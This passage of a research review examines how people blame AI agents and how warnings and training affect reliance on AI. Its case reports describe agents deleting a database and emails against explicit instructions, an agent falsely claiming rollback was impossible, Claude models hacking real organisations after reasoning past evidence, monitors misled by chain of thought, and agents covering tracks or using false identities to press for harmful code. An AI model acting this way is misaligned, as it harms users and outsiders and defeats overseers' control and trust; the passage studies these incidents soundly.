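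The AI's blame rating changed little when a developer appeared in the scenario, so people seem to have divided only the human share of the blame among more humans. Carro and Lagnado see this as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody will be held responsible for what autonomous machines do. Their participants were willing to blame both an AI and a developer for the same crime.

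The last experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an agentic part, which broke into the accounts. When the AI chose the hacking, participants blamed the agentic part more than the language model and rated it more of a cause (78 versus 69). When Brown had ordered the crime, they did not clearly distinguish between the two. It is a little odd that participants blamed the part that carried out the plan more than the part that made it. They may have focused on the part closest to the harm, as people often do when one human gives an order and another acts on it.

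Participants still gave the language model a blame rating of 70 when it was presented separately from its tools. Someone who believes that a language model only predicts words might instead have blamed only the tools. Brown's rating changed more, from 50 when the AI had one part to 28 when it had two, although his actions were the same in both cases. Explaining how an agent works could therefore make its user look less blameworthy simply by giving people more things to blame.

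### Blame leakage

An AI system can't be sued and has no money to pay damages, so any blame a jury assigns to it has to fall on someone else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigated who bears it by asking 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases in which someone had lost $100,000.

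One of the four cases involved an AI agent. The owner of an online electronics shop shared a server with a neighbour who ran a restaurant. The shop owner managed the server, but didn't label the files and ignored two emails recommending backups. The neighbour gave the agent the password and asked it to fix the restaurant's slow website, without mentioning that the server held someone else's data. The agent found the disk full, assumed that orders more than a week old no longer mattered, and deleted them without asking. Most of them belonged to the shop. The other three cases concerned a cloned voice used in a kidnapping hoax, a weight-loss plan, and a leaked manuscript.

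The researchers first taught participants a legal concept of fault. An act counts as fault only if it shows a lack of care, the harm was foreseeable, and the harm would probably not have happened without the act. Participants then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

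They did so in 37% of judgements about the deleted data, but in only about 10% of those about the weight-loss plan, where the AI had recommended seeing a doctor. One juror assigned the agent 65% of the fault for the lost data because it hadn't checked with anyone, and thought the company wasn't directly involved. Another assigned it 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Both jurors blamed the agent, although the first treated it almost as an independent person and the second treated it as a product.

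Nguyen and colleagues then told everyone that an AI isn't a legal person and asked them to redivide the fault among the victim, the company and the user. They call it "blame leakage" when fault moves from the AI to the user or the victim instead of to the company. Three jurors who first divided the fault the same way in the manuscript case show how much the results depend on the measure.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
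|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, by all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second division, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Second division, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Under the absolute measure, the company should inherit all of the AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. Leakage is whatever the company didn't take:

absolute leakage = AI's original share − increase in the company's share

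This is 15 − 15 = 0 for juror A, 15 − 7 = 8 points for juror B, and 15 − (−10) = 25 points for juror C. But juror B only scaled up the other three shares so that they added up to 100 again. The proportional measure allows for this by comparing the company's new share with its original share of the fault that wasn't the AI's:

proportional leakage = 100 × company's original share / (100 − AI's original share) − company's new share

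The first term is 100 × 40 / 85, or about 47. Juror B therefore has no proportional leakage, and juror C has 17 points of it.

Under the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of 97 judgements (73%), to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17. Under the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The absolute figure is useful mainly to someone who already thinks the company should answer for everything its AI does. The proportional figure is better evidence that people turned against the user or the victim, because it excludes those who kept the human shares of blame in proportion.

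Even the lower figure may be too high. Every participant lost the option of blaming the AI, so there was no control group that divided the fault twice with that option available both times. Some people would probably have changed their answers anyway, and some of those changes would have looked like leakage. The victims in these cases had also all contributed to their losses, as the shop owner did by ignoring the emails, so the experiment doesn't show that people would shift blame to a victim who had done nothing.

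A victim could still lose a substantial part of the damages, because many American courts reduce them by the victim's share of the fault. Under juror C's second division, the manuscript's author could recover at most $75,000 of the $100,000, compared with $90,000 if the victim's share had stayed at 10%.

In the same experiment, the path model was fairly good at predicting which party got more blame but poor at predicting how much. Participants had answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. The model predicts, for example, more blame for a party judged to have both the duty and the capacity than for a party judged to have only one of them. In 84% of such comparisons, the party ranked higher by the model received at least as much fault as the other, compared with 58% if the shares of fault were shuffled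 at random. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% for shuffled shares.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator absorbs an excessive share of the responsibility when an automated system fails, even if they had little control. This protects the system and those who built it.

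Nguyen and colleagues point out that blame leakage resembles the moral crumple zone. But leakage begins when people blame the machine and then find that they can't, whereas in a moral crumple zone the operator might take the blame from the start. Leakage can also shift blame onto a victim who never operated anything.

The vignettes give the idea mixed support. Some mock jurors shifted the AI's fault to its user, but Brown, who went shopping while his AI robbed a bank, received much less blame than the developer. This may be partly because the story left no doubt that the developer had failed. After a real accident, outsiders may know only that someone was supposed to be watching, and may not learn for years, if ever, what the company tested. The operator may also have signed a policy accepting a duty to supervise, which in the path model would add to their blame even if they could not realistically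 have caught the fault.

### Does seeing a mind in a machine lead people to blame it?

The human-like-mind theory makes the clearest prediction about blame, and researchers have tested it more than the others. Psychologists use "mind perception" to mean how much agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel) people attribute to something. In studies reviewed in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. They also gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit for a result, even when its autonomy hadn't contributed to the result.

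Shank and DeSanti (2018) used vignettes based on publicised AI failures. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people who read about a moral violation thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but didn't think worse of the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI also tended to blame it more. But Joo (2024) points out in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that Shank and DeSanti measured mind perception without changing it. People who had already decided to blame the AI might have credited it with a mind to justify the blame.

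Joo therefore varied the description of the AI. In one experiment, 163 people read about software that favoured the wrong people for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some read a version that described the software as a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked coffee, owned a dog and loved Star Wars. They rated the AI's fault at 3.03 out of 7, compared with 2.36 among those who read about an ordinary program. The human details were irrelevant to the harm, so they seem to have increased the blame by themselves.

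Participants blamed the AI more without blaming people less. Ratings for the company and the programmer were slightly higher when the AI was Tay, although the differences could easily be due to chance. The results changed when participants had to divide a fixed total of 100%. In the final experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some learned that it was called Tony, played the guitar and could make intentional decisions.

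| Share of responsibility | AI called Tony | Ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 6% |
| Company | 23% | 29% |
| Programmer | 25% | 23% |
| Team managing the AI | 30% | 31% |
| Government | 11% | 11% |

Joo interprets the company's smaller share as a sign that a human-like AI can serve as a scapegoat. This is possible, but the shares had to add up to 100, so any increase for the AI had to reduce someone else's share. The evidence is also thin. The differences for the AI and the company were significant only in one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give p-values of nearly .09 for both. Even the human-like AI, Tony, received only a tenth of the responsibility.

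Nguyen and colleagues found little relationship between the mental abilities people attributed to AI and how much they faulted it. At the end of the study, participants rated how well the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves (agency) and feel pleasure or pain (experience). People who saw more agency assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the legal cases (a correlation of 0.12), as did those who saw more experience (0.11). Both correlations could be due to chance, and the study was large enough to make a true correlation above 0.30 unlikely.

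The two studies may not contradict each other. Joo changed what people thought about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about the products people used at home. Someone who sees no mind in ChatGPT could still imagine one in an agent that deletes files on its own judgement. Two-thirds of the mock jurors gave the lowest rating for both pleasure and pain, so there was little variation to relate to blame. Teaching the jurors a definition of legal fault may also have reduced the influence of mind perception, since lack of care and foreseeability are easier to apply to a company than to Tony's personality.

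Joo collected the data in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Participants may have had few ideas of their own about what an AI was like, so giving it a name and a hobby could have influenced them more easily than it would influence people who now use language models every week. The human-like-mind theory probably increases blame for the machine, but the effect seems small, and it isn't clear that any human benefits from it. None of these experiments tried to induce the word-predictor, lookup or deceiver theory and then measure blame.

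### Why the findings conflict

Researchers disagree about whether people blame machines more than humans. Carro and Lagnado list several studies in which people held the machine more responsible, including studies of automated cars and of everyday work with AI. A healthcare study by Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference in blame between human and machine. Carro and Lagnado report that in a farming scenario tested by Stuart and Kneer (2021), people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision, but Nguyen and colleagues describe that paper's results as relatively similar for all three.

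Some of the disagreement between studies is only apparent, because they compare different things. A study can test whether people blame a machine more than a human who does exactly the same thing, or more than a human who does something else in the same story. The bank vignettes, given to similar groups of people, produced opposite results for these two comparisons. In driving, Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the machine less than the human when the two shared control of a car and both made mistakes. Franklin and colleagues (2021) compared automated cars with human drivers in a range of situations and found that people blamed the automated cars more.

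Results also depend on how the question is worded. Malle and colleagues call responsibility a "hopelessly equivocal concept" because it can mean that someone caused an outcome, had a duty to prevent it, or deserves blame for it. The following three figures could therefore all describe the same public. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 65% of Americans agreed that a generative AI system should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. Only 36% of the mock jurors assigned an AI any legal fault. In the first of Joo's studies, people assigned the AI an average of 8% of the responsibility when they could also name a programmer, a company and a government.

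People also risk little by blaming a machine. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* explains that communities expect people to back up their blame with evidence, because unjustified blame can hurt the person who receives it and reflect badly on the person who gives it. Few people worry about being unfair to software. When participants rate an AI's blame on a separate scale, a high rating may therefore express little more than disapproval of what happened, whereas dividing a fixed total of blame forces them to decide who deserves less of it.

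Vignettes have weaknesses that better wording can't remove. The story supplies facts that people would normally have to argue about, such as whether the AI "decided" something and what the developer knew. Participants have nothing at stake when they answer. Most vignettes also describe dramatic or offensive events, and people may react differently to a routine failure such as a missing invoice.

Above all, the participants are bystanders. Joo cites a study by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people who made decisions together with an AI tended to take responsibility for good results and blame the AI for bad ones. The paper's title says that people blame AI for their own transgressions but not for those of others. A user whose agent has just deleted a client's files is therefore likely to blame the agent more than a mock juror would, and the client may well blame the user. Reports of actual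 incidents include people with such a stake, but they lack an experiment's control over the facts.

### Whether expecting blame makes users check more

Expecting blame could affect how vigilant users are. None of the blame experiments above tested this, because their participants had no work to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested something similar with people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The aid wasn't a language model, and the experiment didn't examine participants' beliefs about how it worked.

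The rule for when a check is worth making suggests how blame and vigilance might be connected. An employee who uses an agent at work may lose nothing personally when an invoice disappears, so the value of a check to them depends on the blame they expect. Suppose the chance of a lost invoice is 2%, counting the invoices would reveal the loss 90% of the time, and the employee would pay $100 to avoid a reprimand. The count is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × $100, or $1.80, to them. If they expect their manager to blame the software and reprimand them only mildly, they would pay perhaps $20 to avoid it, and the count is worth only 36 cents. To someone who stood to lose $300, the same count would be worth $5.40.

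Folk theories could influence this estimate. An employee who sees the agent as a colleague may expect it to take some of the blame, and so check less. They could be wrong, since employers can't discipline software and courts can't fine it, and blame leakage suggests that part of the agent's share may return to the user. One who sees it as a word predictor may expect no such protection and check more. None of these studies measured what users expected to happen to them.

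People who expect blame might also check in the wrong way. An employee who fears a reprimand has a reason to leave evidence that they were careful, such as a note saying they reread the agent's summary, even if rereading it could never reveal that an invoice was missing. Or they might reject anything slightly unusual, because managers notice a missed fault more readily than an unnecessary delay.

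Researchers could separate these effects by having people supervise an agent and telling a randomly chosen half that they would have to explain any fault they missed. If fear of blame made people better at finding faults, their sensitivity (d′) would rise. A fall in the threshold (c) without a rise in sensitivity would mean they were only reporting faults more readily to protect themselves.

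## Case reports of agent failures and how they were explained

After a real failure, the user, the company and the press have to work out what happened, and they often start by asking the agent. The incidents in this section all involve agents, but the evidence on what people believed about those agents is thinner, because it comes mostly from posts and statements people made after the damage.

### Replit and the deleted database

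In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results, broken his instructions and "destroyed months of work in seconds". *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes press coverage of the case, says he had been working with the agent for nine days. The agent's reply therefore exaggerated the loss, unless the contact data was much older than the app.

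The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. Replit has a rollback feature, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, but the agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. According to Replit's introductory documentation, a rollback covered database changes, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying "No ability to rollback", and The Stack also concluded that he believed it.

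The rollback worked. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin reported both the deletion and the recovery on July 18, so the false belief that a rollback would fail probably lasted less than a day. Vanlightly describes him as going against the agent's advice, but he may still have believed the agent. With the database apparently gone, a rollback was worth trying even if it would probably fail.

Lemkin later told Fortune that all AIs "lie". He said that if he had understood this better, the deletion would still have happened, but he would have challenged what the agent told him about it. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a user describing how a folk theory would have changed his vigilance. However, he made this judgement in hindsight, when he already knew which statement was false.

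Reporters also relied on the agent's account. Analytics India Magazine stated as fact that nobody could reverse the deletion. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had apparently tried to cover up what it did. An SFist (2025) headline said the agent panicked, hallucinated and produced a cover-up, which combines theories of the agent as a person, a word predictor and a deceiver.

The evidence does not establish that the agent lied. Fortune noted that it might have made up its answer about the rollback or might have lacked information about what the product could do, and neither requires an intention to mislead. The claim that the agent panicked is harder to assess, because Lemkin could test the answer about the rollback by trying one but had no such test for panic. A model trained on human writing might well describe a mistake as panic whether or not anything like panic had occurred, so its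 use of the word is very weak evidence.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion as a fault in the product that "should never be possible". He offered a refund, and the company began separating development databases from live ones. It also improved rollbacks and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything. These remedies work equally well whether the agent panicked, lied or guessed. Some coverage put more of the responsibility on users. An article quoted in the Spanish post warned that people who program with agents may overestimate what the agents can do.

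### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. It had earned her trust by doing well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails from her real inbox.

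Yue noticed the problem while the agent was still working. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue asks the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, tells it at 6:01 not to do that, and is typing in capitals by 6:03. The agent carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction, in which software compresses the earlier part of a session that has grown too long for the model to take in at once. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction was lost in the process. If so, the common description of the agent "ignoring" her instruction is misleading, because the instruction was no longer in the model's input.

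The loss of an earlier message through compaction can't explain why the agent didn't obey Yue's orders to stop, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may not have passed them to the model until the model had finished what it was doing, but her posts don't establish that. Someone on X suggested that she had told the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted every such instruction she could find. She added that she might have missed one and hadn't yet figured that part out.

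OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, calls the event a malfunction and also says the agent ignored Yue's commands. Fortune (2026) asked what hope there was for everyone else if a specialist at Meta had trouble with compaction. It also reported a debate at an industry conference where the researcher Kate Crawford said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", which suggests a larger loss than 200 emails.

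Because of her job, Yue presumably knew far more about how language models work than most users do. This knowledge helped her explain the failure within hours or days, but it didn't prevent it. Weeks of success on an easy task may have influenced her more than this knowledge did. A single case can't show how often this happens.

### Claude on the open internet

The third case occurred during security exercises, with no ordinary user involved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The exercises asked a model to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

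Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises believed what they had told the models. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

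The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Early in its chain of thought, it had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated. An internal research model eventually recognised a real company and stopped.

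Anthropic's explanation changed over six weeks. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated August 31, blamed both the company's security and the models' conduct. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, judged the models' behaviour misaligned and described two faults: biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents.

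Journalists had published several versions of the story since July. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) mentioned the configuration error in its first sentence. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (2026) described an escape, although Anthropic had said no model deliberately tried to escape. Kanchwala's *When AI Went Rogue* mentioned rogue AI and secret tests in the headline and the mistaken connection in the summary below it.

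The September coverage was just as varied. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reported that the model had gained access "mistakenly". Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Fourth Likely Crime Committed By Its AI* (2026) quoted a remark that the incident would count as a crime if a person had done it. That condition matters because participants in experiments blamed a human more than an AI for the same hacking.

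### A malfunction, a mind or a deceiver

The Mythos 5 incident can support at least three stories. Holders of the word-predictor and lookup theories would probably call it a malfunction.

| Story | Evidence for it | Likely culprit | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The test was connected to the internet by mistake, and the prompt said it wasn't | Anthropic and its testing partner | Isolate tests and monitor them live |
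| Mind | The model identified the possible harm, then reasoned its way past it | The model, and whoever trained it | Train models to stop when a task is impossible or out of bounds |
| Deceiver | The model admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private | The model, or the company | Bring in outside investigators and distrust the model's explanations |

The first two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic now accepts a version of both. Isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but the models' conduct would have been a problem wherever isolation failed. A model can also have "biased reasoning" without a human-like mind, just as Dennett's chess computer could have a strategy without one.

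The evidence that the model was deceptive is weaker. When told its answers would stay private, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal states gave faint signs that it was less certain than its words suggested. Anthropic considers those signs inconclusive and found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

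Some commentators also suspected the company. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the announcement was partly marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of three hacks to OpenAI's one. The September assessment fits this theory poorly because it made the company look worse. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one that employees found more usable, which lacked some of the training meant to teach models to respect limits. Anthropic now calls leaving that training out a mistake. A reader who looks only for a malfunction or a lie could miss this ordinary commercial decision, for which the developer is responsible even if it deceived no one.

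In all three cases, people relied on what they told the agent when they needed a technical barrier. Lemkin declared a freeze, Yue asked the agent to wait, and Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic later tested how long a reminder to stay within the task keeps working by adding one to a replay of the Mythos 5 run. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest item in its input, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns after it. An instruction can evidently become less effective even if no software deletes it, though Yue's agent may have behaved differently.

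### Believing an agent's account of its own failure

Anthropic made a more sophisticated version of Lemkin's mistake. In July it concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation, largely because they had written this in their chains of thought. In September it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims on that basis.

In one of its tests, researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received from its tools to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly done so after only about 1% of its actions. This shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but its stated belief reflected what it was already doing.

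The answers also depended on the question. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 at various points in its run whether it had permission to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model answered every time that the permission did not. A user who had stopped at the first question would usually have been reassured. The second answer was correct, but it doesn't prove better self-knowledge, because a leading question can also produce an admission.

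Automated monitors can make the same mistake as people. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the chain of thought but kept the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

An agent's account can still be useful. The chain of thought helped investigators find the moment when Mythos 5 considered the harm, and monitoring caught another model because it described what it had done. Some confessions also appear to be accurate. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, destroyed it and said that it was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov's lesson is about the consequences of giving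 an agent unlimited permissions, which the user faced regardless of the agent's honesty.

### What incident reports leave out

Incidents become news because they are dramatic. Tom's Hardware has covered an agent that reportedly erased a television show's finished edit (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*) and another that deleted a law professor's notes and apologized (*Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). The second headline attributes the apology to a "humbled agent". A deleted database is hard to overlook, but nobody may ever notice that an agent filed two invoices wrongly, so news reports contain few of the silent defects for which vigilance matters most.

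Case reports also rarely include the number of similar tasks that went well. One exception is Anthropic, which scanned about 481 million records of model activity after finding the fourth incident and found no other incidents as severe. But Claude did much of the reading, the records came from Anthropic's own testing, training and internal use, and the first search had missed a case.

An accurate report of a single run can still mislead. In July Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop. But when Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the run the public had heard about was unusually good.

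The lack of concealment in the four incidents doesn't generalise to other cases either. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story, says investigators found that OpenAI's agents had often tried to cover their tracks in a separate break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns British government tests in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI reports that in the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press for approval of harmful code. The person in charge of the project caught the code and rejected it. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the institute's conclusion that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive.

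People's beliefs before a failure are the hardest thing to establish from these cases. Before their agents failed, nobody asked Lemkin or Yue what they thought a language model was, and both explained the failures afterwards to a large audience. Lemkin called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool" and complained in the same post that it ignored orders. He may have held both views all along, or come to the second only when he saw that the database was gone.

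## Tests of warnings, training and interfaces, and the legal duty of oversight

Lemkin thought he would have challenged his agent's false claims if he had better understood how AIs behave. If he was right, companies could protect users by teaching them more about AI. Companies could also change the task so that faults are easier to catch, whatever the user believes. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, separates remedies that help people understand a system from those that get them to weigh the evidence themselves. Tests of warnings and training mostly involve chatbots or image classifiers, while the main studies of redesigned displays involve a working agent. Hardly any of these trials asked participants what they thought a language model was.

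### Warnings and short lessons

Chatbot companies often print a line near the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Kıyak and colleagues tested such a warning in a randomised trial with medical students, who received diagnostic advice attributed to ChatGPT. According to *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, the warning made no meaningful difference to what the students did. They already gave the advice less weight than is usual in such experiments, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that further warnings have little effect once credibility is this low. A comparison of studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes clear that the trial measured whether students took the advice, not whether they checked it.

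*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger warning. In four experiments, 131 people sorted images into two categories, such as photographs and AI-generated fakes. They first worked alone and later repeated the task with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right about 90% of the time, except in a middle stretch where their accuracy fell in steps to about 45%. All participants read that the AI was good at the task and that they should use its suggestions. One group also read that they should stay cautious, decide for themselves when to rely on the AI, and treat their intuition as a useful sign of errors.

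The cautious group accepted 44% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46% in the other group, and gained slightly less from the right ones. Across both groups, participants who said they distrusted the AI more tended to lose less accuracy to its wrong suggestions but also to gain less from its right ones, as would happen if distrust mainly made them more willing to reject any suggestion.

A lesson about how language models work did no better in a small trial. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave each of 36 Estonian school students one of two texts. Both texts introduced ChatGPT, but the longer one also explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed examples of invented answers and gave advice on using it. The students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, half of which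 were wrong. They could accept each solution or reject it and solve the puzzle themselves.

In the table, a participant "objects" by answering differently from the AI or by rejecting its solution. Sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are again approximate.

| Trial | Group | Objected to wrong advice | Objected to right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau | Neutral instruction | 54% | 14% | 1.17 | 0.49 |
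| Peters and Scharlau | Sceptical instruction | 56% | 15% | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| Puppart and Aru | Short introduction | 44% | 19% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Puppart and Aru | Lesson on how ChatGPT works | 51% | 37% | 0.37 | 0.15 |

The lesson made students reject more advice, both right and wrong, but only the increase for right advice was statistically significant. The trial is too small to show that the lesson reduced students' ability to tell right advice from wrong. The results may also make the lesson look better than it was, because Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds.

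Rejecting a wrong solution didn't usually lead to a right one, either. Students rejected wrong solutions 69 times and then solved the puzzle correctly in 22 of those cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining answers would have been right about 25% of the time.

Earlier experiments were more encouraging. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a short warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. This warning had an advantage over a general disclaimer because it told people when to be suspicious. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text about AI reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice. According to Puppart and Aru, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested language-model advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates, showed that reminders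 to verify an answer reduced both kinds of mistake.

### Wording that expresses doubt

Unlike a disclaimer that appears under every answer, an expression of doubt within an answer can help users tell wrong answers from right ones, provided that it appears more often in the wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and expresses doubt in 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It then expresses doubt in 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so 25% of the doubtful answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the rest (40 of 760). A user with time to check 240 answers would find 60 mistakes by checking the doubtful ones, but only about 24 by choosing at random.

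People do seem to respond to such wording. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which users followed wrong answers less often when the answers contained phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing. The same paper reports that explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources had a more balanced effect. Links may help less in ordinary use, since most of CNTI's interviewees judged a link by the site's name without opening it.

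"I'm not sure" also sounds human, and could encourage people to think that a model notices when it doesn't know something, as a careful colleague would. They might then trust every unhedged answer. That would be especially risky with agents, which often report success after failing. If an agent lost an invoice but confidently reported that everything was in order, a user who relied on hedges would see no reason to check.

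### Training with practice

The most promising result for education comes from a workshop in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended the workshop with 40 who didn't. In the two-hour workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text and why they fail, discussed faulty answers, and practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the result and trying again. Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out something important.

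Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group, but both groups accepted complete prompts about equally often. After using an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers were modestly better. This looks more like greater sensitivity to incomplete prompts than greater general suspicion, although the groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

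Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody has shown that the effect lasts longer than two days, and the experiment didn't test whether pupils checked facts against other sources. Still, the pupils had practised a procedure they could use again, whereas Puppart and Aru's students had only read about one.

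What people say they know about AI is a poor measure of whether training has worked. In Clerc and colleagues' study, questionnaires about AI didn't reliably predict how pupils used the chatbot or how well they did. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned by playing the part of a model in training later averaged 55.2 on AI literacy, compared with 51.4 in a control group, but these scores don't show whether they would catch more mistakes. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which AI-literate people overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Perhaps confident people both learn more about AI and overrate themselves, but a higher literacy score evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement.

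Training users can also change what a chatbot produces. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people make rankings in an imagined survival situation, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. It did so less when participants had been trained to write prompts, but their mistakes still spread into its advice. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training may not be enough and that the systems need to change too.

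None of these lessons involved an agent. They suggest, as the explanatory videos did, that a lesson helps mainly with the problem it prepares people for. The videos helped people notice contradictions but not other kinds of fault.

### Redesigning an agent's display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display would help people find an agent's errors. It reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

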